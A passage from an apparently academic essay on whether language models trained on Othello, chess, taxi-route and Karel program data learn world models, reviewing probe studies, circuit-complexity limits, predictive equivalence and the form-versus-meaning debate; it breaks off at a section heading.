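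*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses these classes to study state tracking. Its easiest example is a light switch. To find out whether a light that starts off is on after a series of presses, one can count the presses and check whether the number is odd. The order of the presses doesn't matter, and a circuit of fixed depth can compute the answer.

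Order matters with three cups, but one can find the ball's final place without following it from swap to swap. Number the places 1, 2 and 0, with 0 for place 3. Swap *a* then takes the ball from place p to 0 − p, swap *b* to 2 − p and swap *c* to 1 − p, in each case keeping only the remainder after division by 3. After *ac*, a ball that started at place 1 is at 1 − (0 − 1) = 2. For a longer list, the swaps' numbers enter the total with alternating signs, so one can add them all at once and then take the remainder. A linear probe can do the addition but cannot take the remainder.

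With five objects, no such shortcut is known. Finding where an object ends up after an arbitrary list of swaps is *NC¹-complete*, so a fixed-depth method for it would yield one for every problem in NC¹. Earlier work had shown that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only TC⁰ problems, given a realistic limit on the precision of their numbers. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no such transformer can track five objects through arbitrarily long lists of swaps. Merrill and colleagues proved the same limit for several *state-space models*, a family of networks that process a sequence step by step and seem designed for tracking states. An older design, the recurrent network, can track the objects with one layer because it applies a flexible update after every token.

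Chess can encode the same problem. Merrill and colleagues put a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8 to e8. A fixed series of moves exchanges the pieces on a8 and c8 while White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1, and similar series exchange the other pairs. Each black move is legal whether the rook or a queen makes it. If the record gives only starting and destination squares, as in the chess experiments of Toshniwal and colleagues, a reader can't tell from the moves which piece is moving and has to track all the exchanges to find the rook. Following the position in this notation is therefore NC¹-complete. It may be easier in standard notation, which names the piece.

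These theorems concern inputs of any length, but chess games are finite, and a transformer with enough layers can track short sequences. In experiments with permutations of five objects, Merrill and colleagues found that transformers needed more layers as the sequences got longer, while a recurrent network needed only one. But transformers also needed more layers for a problem that fixed-depth circuits can solve. Either transformers cannot use the fixed-depth solution, or training doesn't find it.

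In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) tested how well different networks learn g for real chess. They trained a transformer and three modern recurrent designs on about 10 million human games. After every move, the network had to output the contents of all 64 squares and details such as whose turn it was, which castling rights remained and how many moves had passed. They then tested the networks on new human games and on games of random legal moves. The table gives the percentage of answers with no mistakes.

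| Network | Human games, 2 layers | Random games cut to human lengths, 2 layers | Human games, 6 layers | Random games cut to human lengths, 6 layers | Full random games, 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 74.44 | 39.10 | 99.96 | 97.38 | 72.93 |
| SLiCE | 96.57 | 74.65 | 99.95 | 96.60 | 73.46 |
| Mamba-3 | 98.13 | 81.62 | 99.99 | 99.03 | 81.13 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.12 | 88.43 | 99.96 | 98.71 | 61.19 |

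With two layers, the recurrent networks did much better than the transformer, as expected from the theory. With six layers, all four networks were nearly perfect on human games, even in positions reached by sequences of moves that never occurred in training. Every network did worse on random games, although these used the same rules and the same individual moves. Full random games averaged 328 moves, counting each player's moves separately, compared with 69 for human games. After 500 moves, no network got a single position completely right, though each got more than 93% of the individual details right.

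The results only partly fit the theory. The six-layer transformer beat one of the recurrent designs on random games of human length, and Gated DeltaNet fell to last place on the full games partly because it miscounted the moves. Walker and Lyons also showed the networks the correct positions during training, so their results don't establish what a network learns when it only predicts moves. But the networks differed greatly in whether they could compute the positions, even though they all received the same inputs and those inputs fully determined every position.

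### Three tests for a trivial finding

If every activation is a function of the input, researchers need other ways to tell whether a recovered state is an achievement of the network. Kenneth Li, who led the Othello experiment, proposed some with Viégas and Wattenberg in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025). By their definition, a network has a model of the world that produces its input if a simple function of its activations, such as a linear probe, gives a simplified description of that world's state. They then ask whether the model is *learned*, *emergent* and *causal*.

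A model is *learned* if no equally simple function could have read the same state directly from the input. A theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens shows how the input can already contain the state. For a system with n variables, a run of 2n + 1 successive measurements generally contains a complete, if distorted, copy of the state. A pendulum's state consists of its angle and its speed, so five measurements are generally enough. If a network receives the measurements one at a time and its activations contain both angle and speed, it may only have passed on what was already in the input. Li and colleagues make a similar point about counts of which words occur together, which may already contain a rough map of the world.

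By this test, a network has learned the ball's position if a linear probe can find it there, because no linear probe can read it from the tokens. In Othello-GPT, who owns each disc counts as learned, but which squares are occupied does not, because a weighted sum of the moves already gives that. Chawla and colleagues made a similar comparison when they probed their network for which game was being played. Probes on the first four layers did no better than a probe on the raw list of moves, but probes from the fifth layer on did reliably better.

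A model is *emergent* if no equally simple function could read the state from the network's output. This condition excludes unsurprising findings, such as information about a reviewer's mood inside a network trained to report that mood. The chess networks of Walker and Lyons don't meet it because they are designed to output the position. Othello-GPT outputs probabilities for the next move, and it is less clear whether one can easily read the board from those.

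A model is *causal* if changing it changes some aspect of the output in the way its content predicts, as happened in the interventions on Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues give the example of a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Earlier researchers had found a single unit in it that tracked whether a review was positive. Fixing the unit at one value made the network write positive text, and fixing it at another made the text negative, although the unit did not determine every character.

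Li and colleagues do not count perfect performance as evidence of a model. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves so far in a long table. It would compute g without error, but they think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. The example counts against both the objection and a hasty defence of the Othello result. Whether a network has a model depends on how it gets the right state from the input and what it does with that state.

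### What is left of "trivial"

Once the rules are fixed, the moves determine the board, so the recovered board holds no new information. The same is true of everything else in the network, including the activations before training, so this objection gives no reason to dismiss the board in particular. The board is still informative to someone who has only the moves. A person who hears "E3, D3" without knowing Othello cannot tell that a disc on D4 has just changed colour.

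The complaint that getting from input to state takes *no hard computation* is true only of some states. Finding the occupied squares in Othello is easy, but tracking a chess position from squares alone is probably impossible for any transformer with a fixed number of layers if the game is long enough.

Whether the finding is unsurprising depends largely on the second premise, that any good predictor must encode the state. Facts about information or circuit depth don't settle whether that premise is true.

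These results also don't answer the complaint that the board has no content beyond the symbols. A hard computation can still be about nothing but moves. Li and colleagues avoid asking whether a network "understands" its input because they think the question would lead to misunderstandings, and a board could pass all three of their tests without convincing someone who thinks Othello positions are just more form. But that person can no longer rely on the fact that the board is a function of the input, because showing that a state can be computed from symbols doesn't settle what the state is about.

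## Whether a good predictor must encode the state

The second premise of the input-function objection is that any good predictor must encode the state, which sounds obvious for Othello. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) make a similar but more careful claim about chess, that if producing legal moves requires an implicit estimate of the position, then a model that produces them has tracked the position. Whether producing legal moves requires such an estimate depends on how good the predictor is, what kind of machine it is, and what counts as encoding.

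### Histories with the same future

*Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a machine that reads a string of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and reports whether the number of 1s is even. The strings 10110 and 1 both contain an odd number of 1s, so the answer for each is no. If the same digits are then added to both, their answers will always match, so the machine needs only two states, odd and even, and doesn't have to store which string it read.

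Two histories are *predictively equivalent* if they allow the same continuations with the same probabilities. The *Myhill–Nerode theorem*, from the late 1950s, uses a version of this relation without probabilities, in which two histories belong to the same class if they allow the same continuations. If there are finitely many classes, the smallest machine that recognizes the legal sequences without error has exactly one state per class. If there are infinitely many, no finite-state machine can do this.

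A machine with fewer states than there are classes would be in the same state after two histories from different classes. From then on it would treat every continuation of the two in the same way. But some continuation is legal after one history and illegal after the other, so the machine would misclassify it in one of the two cases. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) presents a probabilistic version for systems that receive inputs and produce outputs. Merging all histories that lead to exactly the same predictions gives the smallest machine whose states carry no predictive information beyond what the history provides.

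In Othello, two move sequences that lead to the same board, with the same player to move, belong to the same class. But sequences in the same class can lead to different boards. For example, no move can follow a full board, so all sequences that fill the board belong to one class, whoever has won. The theorem only requires a machine to track the class, which can contain less information than the board.

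### What exact prediction guarantees

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied this theory to sequence models in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They treat a game or a street map as a *deterministic finite automaton*, a machine with finitely many states in which the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. A model *recovers* the automaton if, after every legal history, it can generate exactly the sequences that the automaton allows. It satisfies *exact next-token prediction* if, after every legal history, it gives a probability above zero to every legal next symbol and to no illegal one. They prove that a model recovers the automaton if and only if it satisfies exact next-token prediction.

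A series of moves is legal exactly when each move is legal at its turn, and a model can generate the series exactly when it gives each move a probability above zero at its turn. A model that is right about the next move after every history is therefore right about every series. Conversely, a single move is a series of length one, so a model that is right about every series is right about every next move.

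This proposition means the objection no longer depends on an intuition about Othello. A model that never errs about which moves are legal must allow the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state, and different ones if some continuation is legal after only one of the histories. Its output must therefore match that of a system that holds the state. Othello-GPT predicts legal moves almost perfectly, so according to the objection, anyone who already knew that learned nothing more from the board that the probes found.

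But "recovers" describes only what a model generates. A table of every legal game would recover the rules of Othello in this sense without storing any board positions. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) considers the problem more generally. A network could produce the same output with or without computing the hidden variables behind the data, and the observable data alone give no reason to expect that it computes them.

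In practice, too, a model can make legal moves and still write down the wrong board. Harang and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the first 5 to 50 moves of each of 10,000 chess games and asked it to write down the position. They estimated what share of the four-move sequences that were legal on the board it wrote were also legal on the true board. The share fell from about 60% after 5 moves to about 1.5% in the longest games, while the probability that its next move was legal stayed near one. Harang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may have had trouble with the notation rather than the position. Even so, its legal moves would have been a poor guide to whether it could report the board.

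### What a transformer can put off until later

Suppose the three-cup game goes on for many random swaps, with the ball starting at place 1. Swap *a* exchanges the cups at places 1 and 2, and swap *c* exchanges those at places 1 and 3. After each swap, the record now contains "yes" if the ball is at place 1 and "no" if it isn't. A game might begin *a*, no, *a*, yes.

After *a* the ball is at place 2, and after *c* it is at place 3. The next symbol is "no" either way, so a program that only has to predict this symbol can treat the two places as one. But if the next swap is *a*, a ball at place 2 returns to place 1 and the record continues with "yes", while a ball at place 3 stays where it is and the record continues with "no". So the histories *a* and *c* aren't predictively equivalent, even though they lead to the same next symbol.

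A recurrent network reads a symbol, updates a fixed set of numbers and cannot access the symbol again. If its numbers were the same after *a* and after *c*, they would still be the same one swap later, and it would get one of the two answers wrong. It therefore has to distinguish places 2 and 3 now to predict well later. More generally, according to *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), a recurrent network that predicts the next token as well as possible must hold everything about the past that matters for predicting the entire future.

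A transformer can look back at the earlier swaps, so after the first swap it could compute only that the ball isn't at place 1. When the second swap arrives, it could look back at the list and work out where the ball is now.

Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Belief State Transformer* that, for some kinds of sequence, a model can predict every next token exactly even though the last vector it computes before its output does not alone contain enough information to generate the rest of the sequence with the right probabilities. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) explain that a transformer can look up past tokens whenever it needs them, so nothing pushes it to compress them into a summary at each step.

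Teoh and colleagues change the training to add the missing pressure to encode the state. Their transformer learns to predict the next token, and a small additional network learns to predict the transformer's next final-layer vector from its current one and the next token. If both predictions are perfect, each vector must contain enough information to predict the whole rest of the sequence, because one can read the next token's probabilities from it, pick a token, compute the next vector, and repeat.

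An ordinary transformer's activations preserve the whole history, and therefore the state, even before training. So good prediction can't be what forces them to preserve the state.

Hu and colleagues also discuss a task in which transformers fail to learn something that the input determines and that correct prediction requires. The input lists the connections in a *star graph*, where several separate paths lead out from one starting point, and then gives the start and end of one path. The network has to write out the path between them. After the first step, only one connection leads onward each time, so a network can get every later step right by following the connections. Transformers quickly learn this shortcut, but they choose the first step arbitrarily. With two paths of length 20, they predict nearly every step correctly when given the steps before it, but reach the right end only about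 half the time. Transformers can represent the full solution, but once they have perfected the shortcut, learning the first step is at least as hard as learning to tell whether a long string contains an even number of 1s, which is known to be very difficult with the usual training methods.

### Walkers on a grid

Transformers don't necessarily leave something out just because they can. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes an experiment much like the cup game. A walker takes 20 steps on a square grid, each left, right, up or down, and has to end where it started, at (0, 0). All such routes are equally likely. The networks received up to eight steps and learned to predict the next one.

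In one version, obstacles block (−3, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 0), so the walker can only go up or down from (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), with equal probability. The best prediction for the next step is therefore the same at all three positions. The best predictions for later steps differ because the walk must end at a specific one of the three.

Transformers trained on these walks kept the three positions apart. After the first attention layer, their activations depended mainly on the horizontal and vertical positions, each divided by the number of steps taken, and on the logarithm of that number. Across the versions of the task, these three quantities accounted for 86% to 99% of the variation in the activations. The network averages the steps so far, weighting them about equally. It represents left and right as opposites, and likewise up and down, so steps in opposite directions cancel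 and the average gives the walker's overall movement divided by the number of steps. Later layers turn this into probabilities for the next step.

The transformers thus computed more than the next step required, apparently because attention lets them do so with little computation. The study also trained 60 recurrent networks, which predicted equally well and had to keep the positions apart to do so. But the position accounted for only part of the variation in their activations, where it was mixed with other information. Good prediction therefore determined which histories the recurrent networks had to distinguish, but not how clearly a researcher would find a grid inside them.

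### A street map with impossible streets

The proposition about exact prediction also doesn't cover models that predict very well but not exactly. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and continues until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column. If the columns have room for 1,000 discs each, a program that ignores the board and gives every column a probability of one seventh will predict a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

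Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each record gives an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, a second on routes that were shortest once street lengths had been randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third on random routes. Given new pairs of origins and destinations, the transformers produced routes that were possible 96% to 99% of the time. The first transformer found the shortest route for 97% of the pairs.

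Then the researchers checked whether the networks treated equivalent histories alike. They picked two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, and had the network generate 30 continuations of one route. The network failed if it gave any turn in those continuations a probability of 1% or less after the other route. In a separate test, they introduced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table gives the results as percentages, and its last four columns show how many routes were still possible when each turn had the stated chance of a detour.

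| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection found by linear probe | Equivalent routes treated alike | No detours | 1% | 10% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100 | 92 | 5 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Random | 100 | 99 | 50 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 74 |

(The 100s for legal turns are rounded, and no network was perfect.)

The low scores of the first two networks are partly a result of what they learned. A network trained on shortest routes can be expected to give a legal turn in the wrong direction a probability below 1%. This explanation doesn't apply to the network trained on random routes. A probe could find its current intersection 99% of the time, and it was very good at telling different intersections apart, yet its predictions differed between equivalent routes half the time. It scored 100% when the researchers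 compared only the next turn, so the differences appeared only further along the route. A network can therefore encode its current location accurately while its predictions still depend on the route taken to get there.

Vafa and colleagues collected 6,400 generated routes from each network and used a program to build a map that fit them. The program followed the real streets wherever it could and added a new street only when a route couldn't continue without one. Even for the network trained on random routes, the resulting map contains streets labelled northwest that run east, and others that would need flyovers to cross the streets beneath them. Occasional slips don't explain this, because when the researchers introduced random errors into correct routes at the same rate, the program drew a map much closer to the real one.

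Othello-GPT did better on the same tests when it was trained on random games. It treated equivalent openings alike 98% of the time and continued to play legally after frequent detours. The copy trained on championship games scored 0% on equivalent openings, and with a 10% chance of random detours it completed only 5% of games legally. So near-perfect prediction did come with nearly coherent behaviour in the network that started the debate, but good predictions don't guarantee coherent behaviour in other networks.

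### Orbits, and boards with the same legal moves

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that has learned to predict uses the state when it learns something new. They trained a transformer on the movements of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them.

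The network learned to predict the forces poorly. The researchers searched for a formula that described its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and found a different one each time. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A model that received the true masses, positions and velocities learned the correct law.

Predictive equivalence could account for some of the errors across solar systems. A planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same path whatever its mass, so a network that predicts positions gains little accuracy from representing the mass and may be unable to infer it. This doesn't explain the poor predictions in our own solar system, where each planet's mass is fixed and the force always points toward the sun.

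The researchers also trained networks on Othello, then gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks further on a small number of labelled games. A network that relies on the board when learning should give the same label to two games that have reached the same board. The transformer scored 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, no better than the 0.71 scored by a transformer with no previous training on Othello.

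All the networks were more likely to give different boards matching labels when the boards allowed the same legal moves. In another test, networks with a different design, called Mamba, learned to output the board itself. They often got squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the true one. This looks like the merging of places 2 and 3 in the cup game. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on task-specific rules of thumb, and cite the bag of heuristics in OthelloGPT as related evidence.

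These findings are compatible with the probes that recovered nearly every square from Othello-GPT. A probe is trained on many examples of correct boards, while the labelled games show what a network relies on when it has few examples. The board may be recoverable from the activations even if the network does not generalize from it.

### Chess against an opponent looking for mistakes

Even a network that almost always makes legal moves may make errors that rarely show up in ordinary games. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess transformers, using six collections of games and four training methods, and searched for such errors. They call a model *sound* if the move it chooses is legal after every possible legal sequence of moves. Unlike the test in the taxi study, this one doesn't need a probability threshold, which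 they consider ad hoc.

On new games from the same source as their training games, the networks trained on the larger collections made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. Then a program played white against each network from 1,000 different openings. It played only legal moves, choosing whichever one led the network to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. Against a network trained to predict the next token in 10 million random games, it forced an illegal move in 97% of games. For a network trained in the same way on 16 million human games from the website Lichess, the figure was just under 40%, but it rose to 86% when games started with 60 random legal moves. All 24 networks made illegal moves in some games.

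Balogh and Jelasity also tried choosing moves that would confuse a linear probe trained to read the board. This attack was much weaker. When it led the Lichess network to make an illegal move, the move was legal on the probe's board only 19% of the time. In the other cases, the move was illegal on the probe's board too, but the network still made it. The researchers conclude that the boards recovered by their probes have little or no causal role in most of the networks' predictions.

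That conclusion may apply only to the last layer, where the probes read the board just before the network produces its output. The grid-walker transformers represented position most clearly before their later layers turned it into a prediction, and the interventions on Othello-GPT started in earlier layers. Editing the middle layers of the chess networks could give a different result. But the networks' high rates of legal moves did not guarantee a sound model of chess or predictions that agree with the recoverable board.

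### Whether being forced would matter

The second premise creates a dilemma for the objection. If a network can predict well without encoding the state, then by finding the state we learn something about that particular network. If good prediction requires encoding the state, then finding it is unsurprising, but it is not obvious why that should count against meaning.

The evidence suggests that transformers need not encode the state to predict well. They can predict exactly without a summary of everything the future depends on, and almost exactly while treating equivalent histories differently. Recovering a board therefore provides information beyond how well the network predicts. The form of the representation can also be informative. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* calls the linear representation of such states in trained transformers a "non-trivial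 empirical finding", since good prediction may not require it. Li and colleagues require a world model to be emergent for a similar reason.

The objector is right that a recurrent network that predicts as well as possible must encode the state, so a probe that finds it confirms what one could have proved beforehand. But a state can be necessary for a task and still have content. Suppose a woman playing blindfold chess hears only her opponent's moves and replies legally for forty turns. She could hardly do this without keeping track of the pieces, and people take that as a reason to believe she is thinking about the position. If being necessary for a task deprived a state of content, her need to keep track of the pieces would instead be a reason to doubt that she is thinking about them.

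The objector can reply that the Myhill–Nerode theorem requires a predictor only to distinguish classes of histories, not to encode a board. These classes are the states of the smallest machine, and one can define them entirely by which strings of symbols may follow which. Someone with a complete list of legal Othello games could work them out without having heard of discs or squares. On this view, prediction forces a network to sort strings, and the board is only a convenient way for people to describe the sorting. Whether that is right depends on whether there is anything more to a board position than the moves that lead to it and the moves it allows.

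## Whether a board position is form or something the moves are about

The third premise of the input-function objection is that whatever a system computes from form to predict form is itself form. If so, the recovered Othello board is also syntax, a convenient way of sorting lists of moves. Philosophers described board games in much this way long before anyone trained a network on them.

### The best case for calling the board syntax

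In *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), the philosopher John Haugeland explains formal systems by comparing them with games. Specifying a formal system means saying what the tokens are, how they are arranged at the start, and which moves the rules allow in any given position. Nothing else matters to the game, including whether a chess set is wood or ivory, or whether somebody stole it. People could play by standing on the tiles of a courtyard, and the bishop would be whoever moves as a bishop does. Haugeland adds that people can also interpret the tokens of a formal system as being about the outside world. They interpret the symbols in a payroll program this way, but chess pieces don't seem to be about anything outside the game.

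Gottlob Frege had used chess to make a similar point in the second volume of his *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* (1903). He was attacking the mathematician Johannes Thomae, who held that number signs, like chess pieces, need no content beyond what the rules for handling them provide. Frege replied that people can apply an equation, for example to work out a debt, because it expresses a thought, which is something true or false. He argued that a chess position can't be applied in this way because it expresses no thought.

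Jerry Fodor brought the issue to computers in "Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother" (1978). Some researchers thought they could explain what a sentence means by describing how a computer translates it into instructions for itself. Fodor objected that this only exchanges one set of symbols for another. The same program might be running a war or a chess game, he argued, so the machine's internal workings don't determine what its symbols are about.

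An objector can combine these points to argue that the Othello network turns tokens that mean nothing to it into a representation of a position, which expresses nothing either. On this view, it is hard to see how finding such a computation could be a step toward semantics.

### Formal is not the same as form

"Form" has two senses in this argument. Haugeland calls a game formal because only its tokens, their arrangement and the rules matter. For Bender and Koller, form is the observable side of language. A board position is formal in Haugeland's sense but not in Bender and Koller's, because it is not among the marks in a list of moves. For example, the record "E3, D3" does not include the 58 empty squares.

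A position is also more than a summary of the records that lead to it. In their interventions, Li and colleagues used boards that no legal game can reach. No record leads to such a board, but it still has discs on some squares, and the rules still determine which moves are legal on it.

Frege's point that a position expresses no thought does not show that it is form either, because a statement can be about something that expresses no thought. People talk about trees, for example. Frege himself distinguished the game of chess from the theory of chess. The theory contains statements about positions, and some of these are true. "Black has a disc on E5" is the same kind of statement about an Othello position.

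The moves in a record are sometimes statements of this kind. If a tournament scorer writes "F4" when the player put a disc on E3, the record is wrong, and it could not be wrong if the game were only the record. In a game played by post, though, writing "E3" *makes* the move, so there is no separate event to misreport. Even then, the players use "E3" to tell each other where the next disc goes.

The random games Othello-GPT learned from are more like the scorer's records, because a program produced them by simulating the board. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) treat the board and the rules as the process that generated the data, and they take the Othello experiment as evidence that next-token prediction can recover such a process.

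Fodor's remark is harder to answer. Suppose two armies fought over 64 fields, and the fields changed hands exactly as squares do in Othello. Reports of this war could be the same strings as records of Othello games, and training on them would produce the same network. Nothing inside the network would make its states about the game rather than the war.

But if Haugeland is right that the material doesn't matter, the armies' situation at any moment is also an Othello position, with fields in place of squares. The position would be the same even if nobody can play Othello without meaning to. Fodor's argument therefore leaves open whether the network represents discs or fields, but it doesn't count against the claim that the network represents an Othello position, because anything with the right structure is one.

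### Whether "E3" refers to a square

Someone could accept all this and still deny that the token "E3" refers to anything. Perhaps it only has a role, defined by the moves that may come before and after it. Some theories hold that meaning consists mainly of such a role. Yildirim and Paul mention *conceptual role semantics*, which defines a word's meaning directly by its relations to other words and concepts, and only indirectly by its connections to things.

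Suppose two friends play Othello by telephone, each with a board at home. One has written letters along the top edge and numbers down the side. The other misread the instructions and did the reverse. Their boards look the same once the starting discs are out, because swapping letters and numbers leaves D4 and E5 where they are and exchanges D5 with E4, which are both white. Then black says "E3", and the two friends put discs in different places.

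The friends could play for years without noticing that their boards differ. Any move legal on one board is legal on the other, the same labelled squares change colour, and the friends always agree on the score. They would discover the difference only if one visited the other and pointed to E3.

"E3" has the same role for both friends, but each uses it for a different piece of board. If the token refers to a particular patch of wood or cardboard, its role in the game can't determine which one. If it refers to a place in the game, defined by its neighbours, the lines through it and the starting discs, its role almost completely determines which place it is.

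### Four layouts for the same games

The symmetries of the board determine how much the role leaves open. A square has eight symmetries, four rotations (counting the one that changes nothing) and four reflections. The starting position has white discs on E4 and D5 and black discs on D4 and E5, and four of the symmetries take every disc to a square that starts with the same colour. The table shows what they do to the short game E3, D3.

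| Symmetry | The game becomes |
|---|---|
| Identity | E3, D3 |
| Half-turn | D6, E6 |
| Reflection in the diagonal from A1 to H8 | C5, C4 |
| Reflection in the diagonal from H1 to A8 | F4, F5 |

The four first moves are black's only legal openings. The other four symmetries swap the starting colours, so they can turn a legal game into an illegal one. For example, a quarter-turn takes E3 to C4 or F5, depending on its direction, and neither is a legal opening for black.

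Captures depend only on which squares are adjacent and which lie in a line, and symmetries preserve both. Each of the four symmetries in the table therefore turns every legal game into another legal game with the same number of legal moves at each turn. If players choose at random among these moves, the two games are equally probable.

Suppose someone has only the records and wants to work out which token belongs to which square. If one assignment fits all the games, so do the three others obtained by applying the other symmetries to it. More games can't show which of the four is right, and neither can games between experts, since the experts' choices are equally good under all four layouts. This is true even if nearly everyone opens with the same token.

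The records also don't determine which player is called black. They show who moves first, but would be the same if the colours were swapped throughout. The labels "mine" and "yours", which Nanda and colleagues used for their linear probes, don't depend on which player is called black.

There are about 8 × 10⁸¹ ways to assign 60 tokens to 60 squares, so identifying one takes about 272 bits. Choosing among the four layouts takes only two, so at best the strings determine all but two bits of the layout. Those two bits make no difference to play, but someone would need them to point to E3 on a particular board.

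### A claim of unsupervised grounding

Yuan and Søgaard make a much stronger claim in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They say a model trained to play Othello can identify the right positions on a board without any training that connects moves to boards, and they report "up to 99% accuracy in *unsupervised* grounding". They present this as a counterexample to Bender and Koller.

They trained seven language models on Othello games, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. Then they looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's on the same games. In the supervised version, they specified which activations came from the same moment of the same game. In the unsupervised version, they trained a second network to identify which model each activation came from, and trained the map to make the two sets harder to distinguish. They then refined the map with a further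 procedure. Researchers had developed this method to match words between two languages without a dictionary.

Yuan and Søgaard used cosine similarity, which is 100% when two vectors point in the same direction, to measure how well the activations matched. Across seven pairs of models and two collections of games, the unsupervised scores ranged from 72.6% to 97.2%, and the supervised scores from 69.2% to 93.1%.

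These scores compare one model with another, not with the board. Two networks could agree closely because both represent the position, or because both represent how far the game has gone or which squares are occupied. The models in this comparison had seen only 20,000 games each. After training on that many random games, their top predictions were illegal between 27% and 38% of the time. BART and Mistral, the pair that reached 97.2%, had error rates of 31.7% and 34.4%. So two models can agree closely without either representing the board accurately. The accuracies above 99% that the paper reports are for predicting legal moves after training on the full set of random games.

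The symmetry argument also makes it very unlikely that any method of this kind could identify squares on a labelled board with 99% accuracy. Even a method that recovered the layout perfectly from the structure of the game alone would have to pick one of the four assignments at random. The correct assignment labels all 60 playable squares correctly, each reflection labels only the six on its diagonal correctly, and the half-turn labels none correctly. The average is 18 out of 60, or 30%.

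Yuan and Søgaard describe their aim as finding out whether models learn the layout "up to isomorphism", which allows for such symmetries. They mention the board's rotational invariance only to explain why the best move is often not unique. Some of their evidence supports the weaker claim. In the examples they show from their two best models, the token whose vector is closest to the predicted move's vector belongs to an adjacent square, but the same squares are adjacent in all four layouts.

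### Programs with and without their results

Programs fall between games and ordinary language. As in chess, rules determine what each instruction does. But a program's text need not show what happens when it runs, which is why Bender and Koller thought a model trained only on Java code could not learn to execute it.

Bender and Koller are clearly right about a sufficiently artificial language. If a robot has five instructions, and all five are equally common in a collection of random programs, swapping the names of any two leaves the collection just as probable as before. The text therefore gives no reason to prefer any of the 120 ways of pairing names with actions. Real code contains much more evidence of meaning, including tests that show what a piece of code should return. Bender and Koller concede that a model might learn meaning from programs with such tests, but only if its developers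 had equipped it to recognize and interpret them.

Jin and Rinard (2023) tested a case like this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They used Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid with obstacles and markers. Their version has five instructions: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions and ran each one on five random 8 × 8 grids. Each training text contained the five pairs of starting and final grids, written out square by square, followed by the program, but no grids from partway through a run.

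A transformer with 350 million parameters learned to predict the next token of these texts. Given five new pairs of grids, it had to write a program that turned each starting grid into its final grid. It succeeded about 10% of the time halfway through training and 92.4% of the time by the end.

Jin and Rinard then used probes after each instruction the model wrote to predict which way the robot would be facing, how far it would be from where it started, and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The geometric mean of the accuracies on these three questions was 63.2% for a linear probe and 82.3% for the strongest nonlinear probe. During the second half of training, the scores rose along with the share of correct programs.

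As with Othello, the activations might contain only a list of the instructions so far, which the probe learns to interpret. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the same programs and activations but changed what the instructions do. They then reran the programs under the new rules and trained new probes to predict the new states. If the activations are only a list, a probe should learn to interpret it about as easily under the new rules as under the old ones.

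One set of new rules swaps left and right. The other changes every instruction, so that "move", for example, turns the robot left. The table gives the probes' scores as percentages.

| Probe | Original rules | Left and right swapped | All five changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| Nonlinear, 1 layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Nonlinear, 2 layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

All the probes did best with the original rules, so Jin and Rinard reject the idea that the activations contain only a list. The result is good evidence against it, but the size of the gap varies a lot. When all five instructions change, four of them turn the robot instead of two, so the task may be harder. Swapping left and right is a fairer comparison because it keeps the same kinds of action, but the gap is then only 1.7 points for the strongest probe. A small gap is also consistent with the model representing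 the original states, because a strong probe can convert most paths into their mirror images. The final grids in the input may also explain part of the gap, because they show where the robot ends up under the original rules, which could help a probe guess the original states.

The experiment also doesn't show that the model uses these states, because nobody edited its activations to see whether it would write a different program. The evidence that the model represents future states is even weaker. For states two instructions ahead, the best probe scored 77.3%, while assuming that nothing would change scored 75.6%. For states one instruction ahead, that assumption scored higher than every probe.

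Still, the instructions in this experiment have a meaning by Bender and Koller's standard, and nobody equipped the model to interpret the grids. The result counts against their condition on what the developers must supply. It doesn't refute the Java example, in which the text contains no inputs or outputs. The grids also leave some of the meaning open, because all the training examples would still be correct if someone drew every row from right to left and took "turn left" to mean a clockwise turn.

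### When assertions are enough

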